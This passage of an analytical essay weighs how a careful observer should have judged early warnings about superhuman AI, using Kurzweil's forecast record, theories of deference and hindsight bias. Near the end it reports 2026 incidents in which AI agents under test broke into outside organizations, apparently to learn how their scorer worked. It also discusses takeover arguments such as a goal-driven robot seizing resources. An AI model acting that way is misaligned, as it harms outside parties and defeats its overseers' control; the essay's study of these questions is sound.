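In *Disappointment in the Future* (December 2008), Yudkowsky himself reposted a compilation of Kurzweil's predictions for the decade and remarked that it was not looking good. One reader counted 9 of 31 as right on a generous reading and 2 of 31 on a strict one. Another, Hal Finney, noticed that the forecasts about speech recognition had done especially badly, even though speech recognition was the one field in which Kurzweil was an acknowledged expert.

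A careful observer could also have checked some of Kurzweil's starting figures. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Dan Luu, who later reviewed the records of well-known futurists, found that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, was arguing by 2002 that growth of this kind levels off. Kurzweil replied that they disagreed only about when it would level off.

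### Marking Kurzweil

Formal scorings of the forecasts came too late for an observer in the 2000s, but they show how much the result depends on who does the scoring. In January 2010 Kurzweil reported that 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years. In a longer review that year, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he counted 147 predictions in the book they came from.

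Stuart Armstrong, who had already studied the dates people gave for human-level AI, organized an independent check in 2013. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated them separately. In 2020, another 34 volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results.

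| Marker | Predictions marked | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | Not comparable |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not comparable |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

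Much of the spread comes from how markers divide a prediction. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's method counted this as two statements, one false and one true, while a stricter marker would count one failure. If every prediction had three independent parts, each with a 42% chance of being right, a marker who scored the parts separately would pass about 42% of them, while one who required all three to be right would pass about 7% of the predictions. Luu worked from a different list, so the match with his figure is a coincidence, but two honest markers could reach scores that far apart in this way.

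Kurzweil was generous in another way when he marked his own predictions. He had predicted that three-dimensional computer chips would be common by 2009, and he insisted that they were. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey projecting that they would make up only about 6% of the market outside memory chips by 2015. Kurzweil also counted displays built into eyeglasses as a success because a few existed. In a reply that the Foresight Institute reposted, he complained, with some justification, that Newsweek had marked several true predictions as false.

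None of the scorings had a proper baseline, because nobody knows how an ordinary educated person would have scored on the same statements. Armstrong still thought that even 30% was much better than chance for forecasts this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems about right, and the poor self-assessment matters more here because a forecaster who marks his failures as successes has no reason to change his method.

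### Guilt by association and fair comparison

The fact that Extropians believed the warnings and were strange is not a good reason to reject them. People with strange beliefs, such as those who pay to be frozen, also hold true ones. Disliking the believers is also a bad reason. Grba recounts that Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians list in 1996, for which he apologized in 2023. The email is a good reason to think badly of his conduct, but it has no bearing on whether a machine told to make paperclips would stop when people objected.

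A fair observer could still think the warnings less likely to be true if they came from the same process as the failed forecasts, because the failures are evidence of how reliable that process is. Luu reasoned this way in 2022 about longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future. According to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, he took the futurists' poor record as evidence against longtermists' long-range predictions. Karnofsky had judged past futurists more kindly on his blog Cold Takes, writing that Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were neither oracles nor "blindly casting about".

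The failed transhumanist forecasts should have counted against the AI warnings only if the warnings shared whatever made those forecasts fail. The cause could be a method, such as extending a trend without asking what drives it. Luu found that poor forecasters applied one big idea to every subject and seldom examined their past mistakes. The cause could also be the type of claim. Forecasts about what people will buy often fail because customers prefer something else, such as a keyboard, but that isn't evidence of how a machine would pursue a goal. Or the cause could be how forecasters are selected. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that publishers choose the most exciting predictions, so the ones the public hears are likely to be wrong.

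How much the failed forecasts should lower the probability of the speed claim depends on how sure the observer is that the same method produced both. Suppose the claim would deserve a probability of 20% on its argument alone, and that 4% of the forecasts of sudden transformation made by transhumanists' usual method come true. If there is a one in three chance that the claim came from that method, its probability is a third of 4% plus two thirds of 20%, or about 15%. These figures are invented, but they show that a poor record of related forecasts can noticeably lower a claim's probability without settling whether it is true.

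Like Kurzweil, Vinge and Bostrom relied on the growth of computing power to argue for **the possibility claim**. But Kurzweil's forecasts about computers did better than his forecasts about society, and his usual mistake was expecting things too early. In 2009, his date for a machine that could pass for human, 2029, was still twenty years away. If progress took three times as long, the date would be 2069, which is still within the century. His failures were therefore more a reason to expect such a machine later than to doubt the claim, so multiplying its odds by 0.9 seems enough.

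**The speed claim** deserved a larger cut. Kurzweil's central idea was that progress speeds up further progress, and the intelligence explosion has the same form. Luu describes how this idea misled Kurzweil about computer chips. Kurzweil fitted a curve to past performance and expected growth to accelerate, while engineers already knew of physical limits that would slow it down. The speed claim also depends on what limits each round of improvement, which can't be learned from the general form of the argument. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post told people worried about a sudden takeoff to remember the modest fate of dictation software. However, Kurzweil expected a smooth climb across the whole economy, so his misses did not directly test whether one project could leap ahead. The 15% in the example corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 0.7, which is reasonable if the observer has not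 already made the same deduction for Yudkowsky's own failed nanotechnology forecast.

The goals claim came from the same people as the failed forecasts but otherwise had little in common with them. It gave no date and did not extrapolate a trend. Omohundro argued from the theory of rational choice, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines his paper and Kurzweil's book as separate cases. An observer should have discounted their enthusiasm for the claim but had little reason to discount the argument itself.

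### Did the warnings break with their milieu?

A defender could answer that even the modest cuts are unfair, because the warnings contradicted what transhumanists wanted to believe. Someone who hopes that AI will make him immortal has a motive to think it is coming soon, but not to think it will kill him. Yudkowsky had held the hopeful view, gave it up and then, in front of his own readers, criticized Kurzweil, the movement's most famous forecaster. He objected to Kurzweil's method as well as his results, asking where Kurzweil got all his "burdensome details", since every detail added to a forecast gives it another way to be wrong.

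The counter-reply is that predictions of doom and utopia can share one template, in which a new technology arrives within a lifetime, quickly escapes ordinary limits and decides everyone's fate, and a few people see it coming. Drexler had described both abundance and grey goo in the same book. The institute also presented two possible futures, since a Friendly AI was supposed to bring about the good one that a carelessly built AI would destroy. Believing in catastrophe can also be attractive, because it makes the person giving the warning important.

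The defender is right about the goals claim, on which the warnings did differ from transhumanist thinking. But Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected machines to surpass people and progress to feed on itself, and predicting a bad outcome does not make those shared premises more likely. The failed forecasts should therefore still lower confidence in both premises. They should also somewhat lower confidence in the prediction of catastrophe, because the argument that builders could not correct a mistake depends on rapid progress.

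### The inference in 2025 and 2026

Critics still trace present fears about AI to transhumanism. Fisher and Severini place hopeful and fearful forecasters in one camp of "transformationalists", descended from Vinge and Kurzweil. They point out that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), rejected both men's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys, so their answers may have reintroduced the old assumptions. This is a fair use of the inference because it identifies how the bias could have carried over. Their argument concerns timing, and they explicitly set aside whether the machines would do harm.

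Sceptics made inaccurate forecasts too. Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to early figures for internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. Use in the United States is now about 92%. He offered the number as a rough illustration, but an observer who counts failed curve-based forecasts against transhumanists should also count them against sceptics.

Grba goes further and links research on existential risk to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry. He also makes objections that do not depend on where the ideas came from. For example, he argues that Bostrom never explained how superintelligence would arise, and that a program built to pursue a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Omohundro had already answered the second objection in 2008 with the example of a chess robot that seizes resources as a means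 of winning at chess.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are also critics, but they think tracing ideologies is insufficient. They cite Gebru and Torres, who grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and object that such work offers little reflection on whether the predicted futures are plausible. They therefore reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Several of the papers assumed that a dangerous machine would be conscious or sentient. That is a weakness in those papers, but Omohundro's chess robot could be dangerous without being either.

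## When should an observer judge the argument, and when its source?

Kurzweil's failed predictions and the Singularity Institute's boasts are evidence about the people making the claims. Omohundro's chess robot is an argument, and its quality doesn't depend on who made it. A careful observer had limited time but needed to consider both kinds of evidence, because someone who judges only arguments will eventually accept a clever but false one he can't check, and ignoring the arguments would mean rejecting true ideas that start among odd people on a mailing list.

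### Why laymen defer

The philosopher John Hardwig defended relying on sources in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), arguing that a layman can reasonably believe something without having any evidence for it, as long as he has good reason to think somebody else does. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, and thought that if this was irrational, so was much of what anyone in a complex society believes. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. His example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

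Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A patient whose doctors disagree, he wrote, should not read up on his illness and then make his own diagnosis. But he thought laymen could refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. He thought such personal objections mattered more when a layman raised them than when another expert did, because the other expert can test the argument itself. This is a respectable reason for a layman to look for signs that a source is a crank.

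Hardwig also wrote that "rational deference becomes impossible" if a layman cannot find out who the experts are, and that if the best experts disagree, the layman has to suspend belief or choose on some other basis. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), a philosophy paper, calls it "extremely unpromising" for a novice to settle such a dispute himself, because training gives experts a significant edge. AI researchers had that edge on the possibility claim, but hardly anyone had it on the goals claim.

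### A reader who can be argued into anything

The blogger Scott Alexander described the danger of relying on arguments in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This stopped when he read other crackpots. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so he realized that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. He decided to believe the professors and ignore any argument against them, however good it sounded.

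If unsound arguments convince a reader as often as sound ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change his mind. Alexander called sticking with one's prior in that case the correct Bayesian response. If 80% of sound arguments convince the reader but only 40% of unsound ones do, the ratio is 2. An observer therefore needed to know how easily unsound arguments about AI convinced him.

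Yudkowsky had once argued that a superintelligence would be moral, but by 2008 he was arguing that almost none of the possible superintelligences would leave people alive. Readers could use this reversal to test how well they judged such arguments. Those who found both cases equally convincing should have changed their minds very little about what goals a superintelligence would have. Those who could say where the earlier argument went wrong had some reason to trust their own judgment.

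Alexander still trusted his own reasoning in most cases, and kept learned helplessness for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. He was glad that some people never learn it, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong. If everyone had ignored strange arguments about AI, a true warning would have spread no further than a false one.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

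Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig was too quick to call a layman's trust blind. He asked how a novice could choose between two rival experts and listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use. The paper appeared in July 2001, so the observer could have used it.

The first kind of evidence is the experts' arguments. Experts rely heavily on statements whose truth a novice can't judge, which Goldman calls esoteric, so a novice can rarely judge their case directly. He can still notice when only one expert answers every objection, though Goldman warns that a polished debater may only look better informed. Yudkowsky did well by this standard against Hibbard on smiley faces and poorly on regulation. He also didn't settle the suggestion of a tool AI. This evidence slightly favoured the goals claim.

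Goldman's second source of evidence is agreement from other experts, which he thinks people often overrate. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence. Goldman used Bayes' rule to show that a second believer adds evidence only if he is more likely to share the first one's belief when it is true than when it is false. LessWrong readers who had learned the argument from Yudkowsky's posts therefore added little, while Omohundro added more because he had his own argument.

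The third is other experts' assessments, including formal credentials. Goldman treats a degree as a sign that established experts think the holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. Yudkowsky had no degree, which mattered for the institute claim because universities teach and test programming. It mattered less for the goals claim because there was no agreed body of facts about superhuman machines to master.

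Goldman's fourth source of evidence is the experts' interests and biases. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The institute depended on donors who believed its claims, and Yudkowsky had the more tempting reward of being the man who saved the world. AI researchers had reasons to reassure the public, which funded them. Evidence of bias helps a novice choose between experts when one side is clearly more biased, but neither side clearly was in this case.

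Goldman thought the last source, the experts' track records, might be the best. A novice in 2000 could not have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown expertise that a novice can recognize. Yudkowsky's early predicted dates had failed this test by 2009, which counted strongly against the institute claim. But nobody had a record, good or bad, of predicting how superhuman machines behave.

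### Screening off

The source stops mattering once an observer knows everything about the argument that its source could indicate. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it is on, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

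Yudkowsky thought that arguments screen off experts in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. Once a reader knows the arguments fully, the expert's belief has nothing left to tell him:

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

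This conclusion suited a man without credentials, but the mathematics is standard and a reader can check it without trusting him.

An observer can judge an argument without regard to its source only if they know the argument fully. Yudkowsky admitted that in practice nobody can stop relying on authority entirely, because a good authority is more likely to know of counter-evidence that the argument leaves out. Judging a step may also take intuitions that come from thirty years' experience. A commenter named Robin, presumably Hanson, objected that full technical cases are rare, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually err by giving authority too much weight.

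Suppose an argument is sound only if both of its steps are right, and the observer has confirmed the first but can't check the second. He guesses that a reliable author gets such steps right 60% of the time and an unreliable one 10%. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the author is reliable, the argument has a 35% chance of being sound. If the author's boasting lowers that 50% to 20%, the argument's chance of being sound also falls to 20%. But if the observer later confirms the second step, the argument is sound whatever he thinks of the author. The figures are invented, but they show that an author's character matters only through the steps readers can't check.

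### What a layman could check

The 2008 debate with Hanson is a good test because Yudkowsky's conclusion was so extreme. He imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that economic output might plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week once the AI had nanotechnology. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel identified four main reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting such a jump.

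A layman could use simple arithmetic to check the claim that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it takes two bits to store. That makes 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. But a genome builds a brain that then learns for twenty years, and the layman could not tell how much of a person's intelligence comes from the learning. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating this kind of accumulated content, along with computing power.

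Yudkowsky noted that chimpanzees do no science, although their brains have mostly the same architecture as ours. But human brains are also about three times as large, so the comparison doesn't show that a small change in design was enough to make science possible. He also pointed out that natural selection, a simple process, had produced the human mind. But it took billions of years and an enormous number of animals, so it is a poor precedent for a small team with little computing power.

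The remaining reason was that the brain does not look very complicated compared with an operating system. A layman had to take this on trust, because judging it requires understanding both, and neuroscientists did not yet fully understand the brain.

The observer could check most of Yudkowsky's facts, but not the step from those facts to a world-changing jump by one small project. His judgment still mattered for that step, and his record of expecting sudden change too soon was a reason to discount it. Garfinkel later commented that very high confidence in a fast takeoff would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s because the arguments had significant gaps.

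| Claim | What a layman could check by 2009 | What he had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | The growth of computing power, and that a physical brain can think | How much computing a brain does, and how hard the software would be |
| Speed | The size of the genome, and what chimpanzees achieve | That a few insights would let one project leap ahead |
| Goals | The chess robot's arithmetic, and the theorem about consistent choices | How likely people were to build such planners, and how often they would get the goal wrong |
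| Institute | Its staff, its budget and its missed dates | A theory it had not published |

The observer should therefore have judged the institute claim almost entirely by its source and the goals claim mostly by its argument. But checking each step of an argument might not have revealed what it left out. Every step of the chess robot example holds up, yet the example omits the possibility that someone might build a powerful tool with no goals of its own. The comments under Yudkowsky's posts were useful because his critics mentioned things he had left out.

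### Garfinkel and Ngo on deference

Garfinkel argued in 2022 that, because Yudkowsky's record was mixed, people should not defer to him on AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He still thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously. Nobody can examine every idea, so someone who finds important ideas early deserves attention even if his probabilities are wrong. Ngo argued that hindsight makes it easy to forget how hard the arguments were to invent. He also warned that people who trust only cautious voices may be deferring to people who are deferring to others. This is a version of Goldman's problem with the guru, because each person who defers adds no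 evidence to what the first person had.

Garfinkel did not dispute Yudkowsky's originality, but he later pointed out that being first can count against a person's judgment, since one way to be early is to be more confident than the evidence allows. A sceptic who changes his mind has at least shown that he can revise his views. Garfinkel also conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's poor forecasts against his long head start on the subject, so Garfinkel's conclusion was less well supported than it looked.

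They also disagreed about how much the exact probabilities matter. Ngo thought that if Yudkowsky's figures were twice as high as they should be, correcting them would rarely change a decision about funding research. Another commenter gave the counterexample of work to prevent pandemics that could cause human extinction. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, that work makes a difference in only one future in ten thousand, but if the chance is 50%, it makes a difference in half of them, so its value differs by a factor of 5,000. Ngo's point holds for modest overconfidence, but not for claims of near certainty.

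Ngo has the better answer to whether the observer should have spent weeks reading the warnings. Hardly anyone besides Yudkowsky was working in 2001 on what a superhuman machine's goals should be, and an observer who ignored him because of his manner would have missed the question. But this report is about how probable the claims were, and Garfinkel's answer is more useful for that, because someone can be the first to notice a danger and still have little idea how likely it is.

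In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) proposed deferring to the advice that follows from other people's worldviews, instead of to their probabilities. He had earlier suggested, in the comments on Garfinkel's post, judging people by how well their past advice would have worked out. The early institute does poorly on that test, because by 2008 Yudkowsky had disowned his own advice to build a self-improving AI as quickly as possible.

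## How far does hindsight distort the score?

Anyone who judges the early warnings now knows how the next fifteen or twenty years went, which a careful observer in the 2000s did not. Modern readers find it hard to set that knowledge aside. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war had four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of them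 were told a false one. All the students then estimated from the passage how likely each outcome had been.

| Outcome | Estimate without an ending | Estimate by students who read that it happened | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

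Fischhoff ran this design six times, using a near-riot in Atlanta and the therapy of two people as his other events. Reading an ending made it seem more likely to students in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It roughly doubled the odds they gave that ending on average, though the factor varied from 1.2 to 3.5.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp setbacks. One set of students rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had.

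Two further experiments come closer to the task of judging, in 2026, what a careful observer should have thought of warnings in 2005. In the first, Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they had not read it. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high. In the second, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not known the ending. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

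In *Hindsight bias*, Yudkowsky retold the Gurkha experiment and wrote that people who know the answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was. That is too strong for the average study. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who knew the outcome gave a higher estimate than about 65% of those who did not. Almanac questions produced larger effects than real events. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had combined 122 studies and called the effect small, though their figure works out to about the same size.

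Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of replications, lists one success with 890 people and two failures. The bias is probably real, but doubling the odds is only a rough guide to its size.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is a related error: people grade a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with only 20 people. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated their first experiment with 692. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. He or his doctor decided to go ahead. Some participants then read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated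 the decision.

On these figures the man could expect 10 more years without the operation and about 13.8 with it (92% of 15). The outcome of the operation does not change those averages, but participants rated the decision much worse when the operation failed, by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said outcomes should not count rated it 0.64 standard deviations worse after a failure.

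When the Singularity Institute was founded in 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build AI quickly, largely because he expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and destroy the world. An observer should judge the decision to start the institute by that reasoning, which was poor. Here too, hindsight makes the decision look far-sighted, because AI has since become enormously important.

### Can people correct for it?

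Warnings alone have not reduced hindsight bias, so the many LessWrong readers who know about the bias have little protection from it. Roese and Vohs's review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) found one remedy that had worked consistently, which is to explain how things could have turned out differently. In one study, doctors who already knew the correct diagnosis of a case showed less bias, though still some, after giving a reason for each of the other candidate diagnoses. Two or three alternatives are enough, and people who struggle to think of a tenth may decide that the actual outcome was inevitable.

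Guilbault and colleagues report a less encouraging result. Studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not find smaller effects than other studies, though their analysis may have pooled this remedy with weaker ones. Expertise helps mainly where people get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do, and forecasters of superhuman machines get almost none.

Two alternative histories, neither of them absurd in 2005, would have changed how the same early warnings look today. In one, neural networks never improve much with size, and AI in 2026 consists of better chess programs and dictation software. The foreword declaring that Earth needed Flare, the institute's abandoned programming language, would then look like the most revealing thing it published. In the other, a laboratory builds self-copying nanomachines in 2012, and Yudkowsky's 1999 essay becomes famous while his work on AI goals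 gets little attention.

### What later events show about the four claims

Using later knowledge isn't always a bias. Roese and Vohs give the example of a doctor who can see a tumour on a recent X-ray. She should use that X-ray to treat the patient, but she should not blame a colleague who had only an earlier one that looked fine. Similarly, later events are good evidence about whether the warnings were true, but an observer in the 2000s did not have that evidence when deciding how far to believe them.

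**The possibility claim** is much more probable now than it seemed in 2009. *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that Anthropic's Claude AI models write 90% of the company's code, by the company's own count. Concern now also comes from inside the field. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic warning that the technology could threaten human survival, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The company still released new versions of its most advanced models on 9 November. The claim has not yet come true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates them well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

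Success came in a way the institute had not expected. Selman noted in his slides that the core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He took this as support for Hans Moravec's view that hardware was the main obstacle. This favours Vinge and Bostrom, who had extrapolated computing power, over Yudkowsky, who expected original software to be decisive.

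The speed claim is unresolved. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

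The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If AI caused two thirds of the extra speed, for example, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.6 times the old one, which is less than double. METR also examined unreleased models, one of which finished training only in September or October.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promises the company's own analysis in the following weeks. He also says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but progress had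 less than doubled, so either their reports are inflated or much of that work does little to speed up progress.

Doubling the pace over a year is far slower than the speed claim described. To fit ten years of progress into two weeks, a project would need to go 260 times as fast, or about eight doublings, and Anthropic has had roughly one. Further doublings might come faster, and METR saw no significant bottleneck to more progress.

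The claim also requires one project to leave the others behind, and the redactions are evidence about that too. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers, which makes sense only if rivals could use it. Progress that spreads so easily makes a runaway lead less likely, although secrecy may preserve one project's lead for a while.

AI agents exceeded their instructions several times in 2026, which bears on **the goals claim**. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests. In its card of 1 September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of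 catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that such disclosures had created.

The Hugging Face attack resembles Omohundro's chess robot, because the agents had an ordinary task and took something off limits that might help with it. It shows that developers still fail to keep capable agents within bounds. But the goals claim is about machines that people could not stop, while these agents were far from superhuman, and people found out and responded. Incidents like this were also quite likely even if the claim is false, since careless training can produce an agent that oversteps but would not wipe out humanity. If their probability was 90% with the claim true and 60% with it false, seeing them should multiply the claim's odds by only 1.5.

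**The institute claim** failed in its original form. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the 2008 debate, reports that as late as 2006 the institute's website asked for money to create a self-improving AI. The institute never built one, and large companies with far more money and computing power now run the projects in which AI helps develop its successors. The institute did persuade many people to worry about the problem. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't fulfil the claim the institute made in 2000 and 2004, and a sympathetic reader can easily mistake one for the other.

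### Mistakes in both directions

Believers tend to forget the failed forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had asked people to estimate the chances of events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the same people later recalled their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to those they thought had not. A supporter of the institute who in 2001 accepted a forecast of powerful AI in 2008 or 2010 could similarly remember having expected it in the 2020s.

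The observer may also remember being convinced earlier than he was. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people followed an unfolding event and repeatedly estimated how it would end. They later recalled the rises and falls in their confidence accurately but dated each one too early. The old Wikipedia article that dated the institute's turn to safety to 2005, before its official language had changed, may contain a similar mistake.

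Being right about one thing can also make people overrate their judgment in general. In another experiment that Roese and Vohs report, people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those who learned they had guessed correctly later rated themselves as better at understanding other people. Someone who took AI seriously in 2005 may likewise conclude that he is a good judge of arguments, though he was wrong about the dates and the method.

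Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they read later overconfidence back into 2005. After giving some early dates, Yudkowsky became vague about timing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that neither man held the confident, short timelines common today, and that the positions people remember from the debate differ somewhat from the ones in the text. Sceptics who say the institute spent the whole decade announcing imminent doom are combining Yudkowsky's dates from 2001 with the certainty in the title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

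Fischhoff's average gives a rough correction for hindsight bias on the possibility claim, which later events have come closest to settling. Suppose a reader today thinks a careful observer in 2005 should have given that claim a 60% chance. If knowing about later progress has doubled the reader's odds, which is the average effect, the corrected figure is about 43%. Fischhoff's smallest and largest factors would give 56% and 30%. The institute claim needs the opposite correction, because its failure now looks more inevitable than it was, though observers could see the missed deadlines and unpublished theory at the time.

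We don't yet know whether the claims about speed and goals are right. A reader who already expects a catastrophe, or is sure there won't be one, treats that forecast as the outcome and then finds that the texts of 2005 pointed towards it.

### The warnings nobody rereads

People reread the institute's early documents because AI became important, but hardly anyone rereads the other warnings posted to the Extropians list in the same years. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians give prominence to the forces that won while "thrusting into the background those which they have swallowed up".

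This selection, usually called survivorship bias, makes the people on the lists look wiser than they were. Suppose they issued 40 warnings of catastrophe over ten years, and each had a 5% chance of looking good two decades later. The chance that at least one would look good is then about 87%. A historian who starts from that warning will be impressed by its author, even though someone on the lists was very likely to have issued one that looked good. Nobody seems to have counted the real warnings, so the true figures could be quite different.

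Yudkowsky's warning about nanotechnology is now forgotten, but it is easy to find because he also warned about AI. An observer who read the mailing lists at the time saw it next to the warnings about AI, usually in the same tone, and could learn from it how readily these writers predicted disaster. A modern reader who follows a link to a single essay never sees it.

Survivorship reduces what the success of a warning says about its author, but it does not affect arguments that readers can check for themselves.

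### A fairer test

Anyone who scores the early texts today, as the tables above do, knows what happened next. The danger is greatest for the scores that depend on judgment, such as how clear a mechanism was, and least for those that depend on counting missed dates. A fairer procedure would have four parts:

1. Use only documents with a reliable date, in the version that readers saw at the time. This excludes later recollections, such as Yudkowsky's 2008 account of what he realized in 2002.
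2. Choose the markers and write down how to score them before anyone reads the texts.
3. Mix the institute's texts with others from the same forums, picked at random from messages that made large claims about the future.
4. Give them to scorers who know neither the authors nor the outcomes.

Hiding the subject from scorers is the hardest part, because everyone knows that AI became important. An editor could remove names and replace "AI" with an invented term, but scorers would probably still recognize AI from a description of a machine that rewrites itself. Showing them short extracts, such as an objection and the author's reply, might work better. The editor could also ask scorers afterwards to guess the subject, then compare the scores from those who guessed correctly with the scores from the rest.

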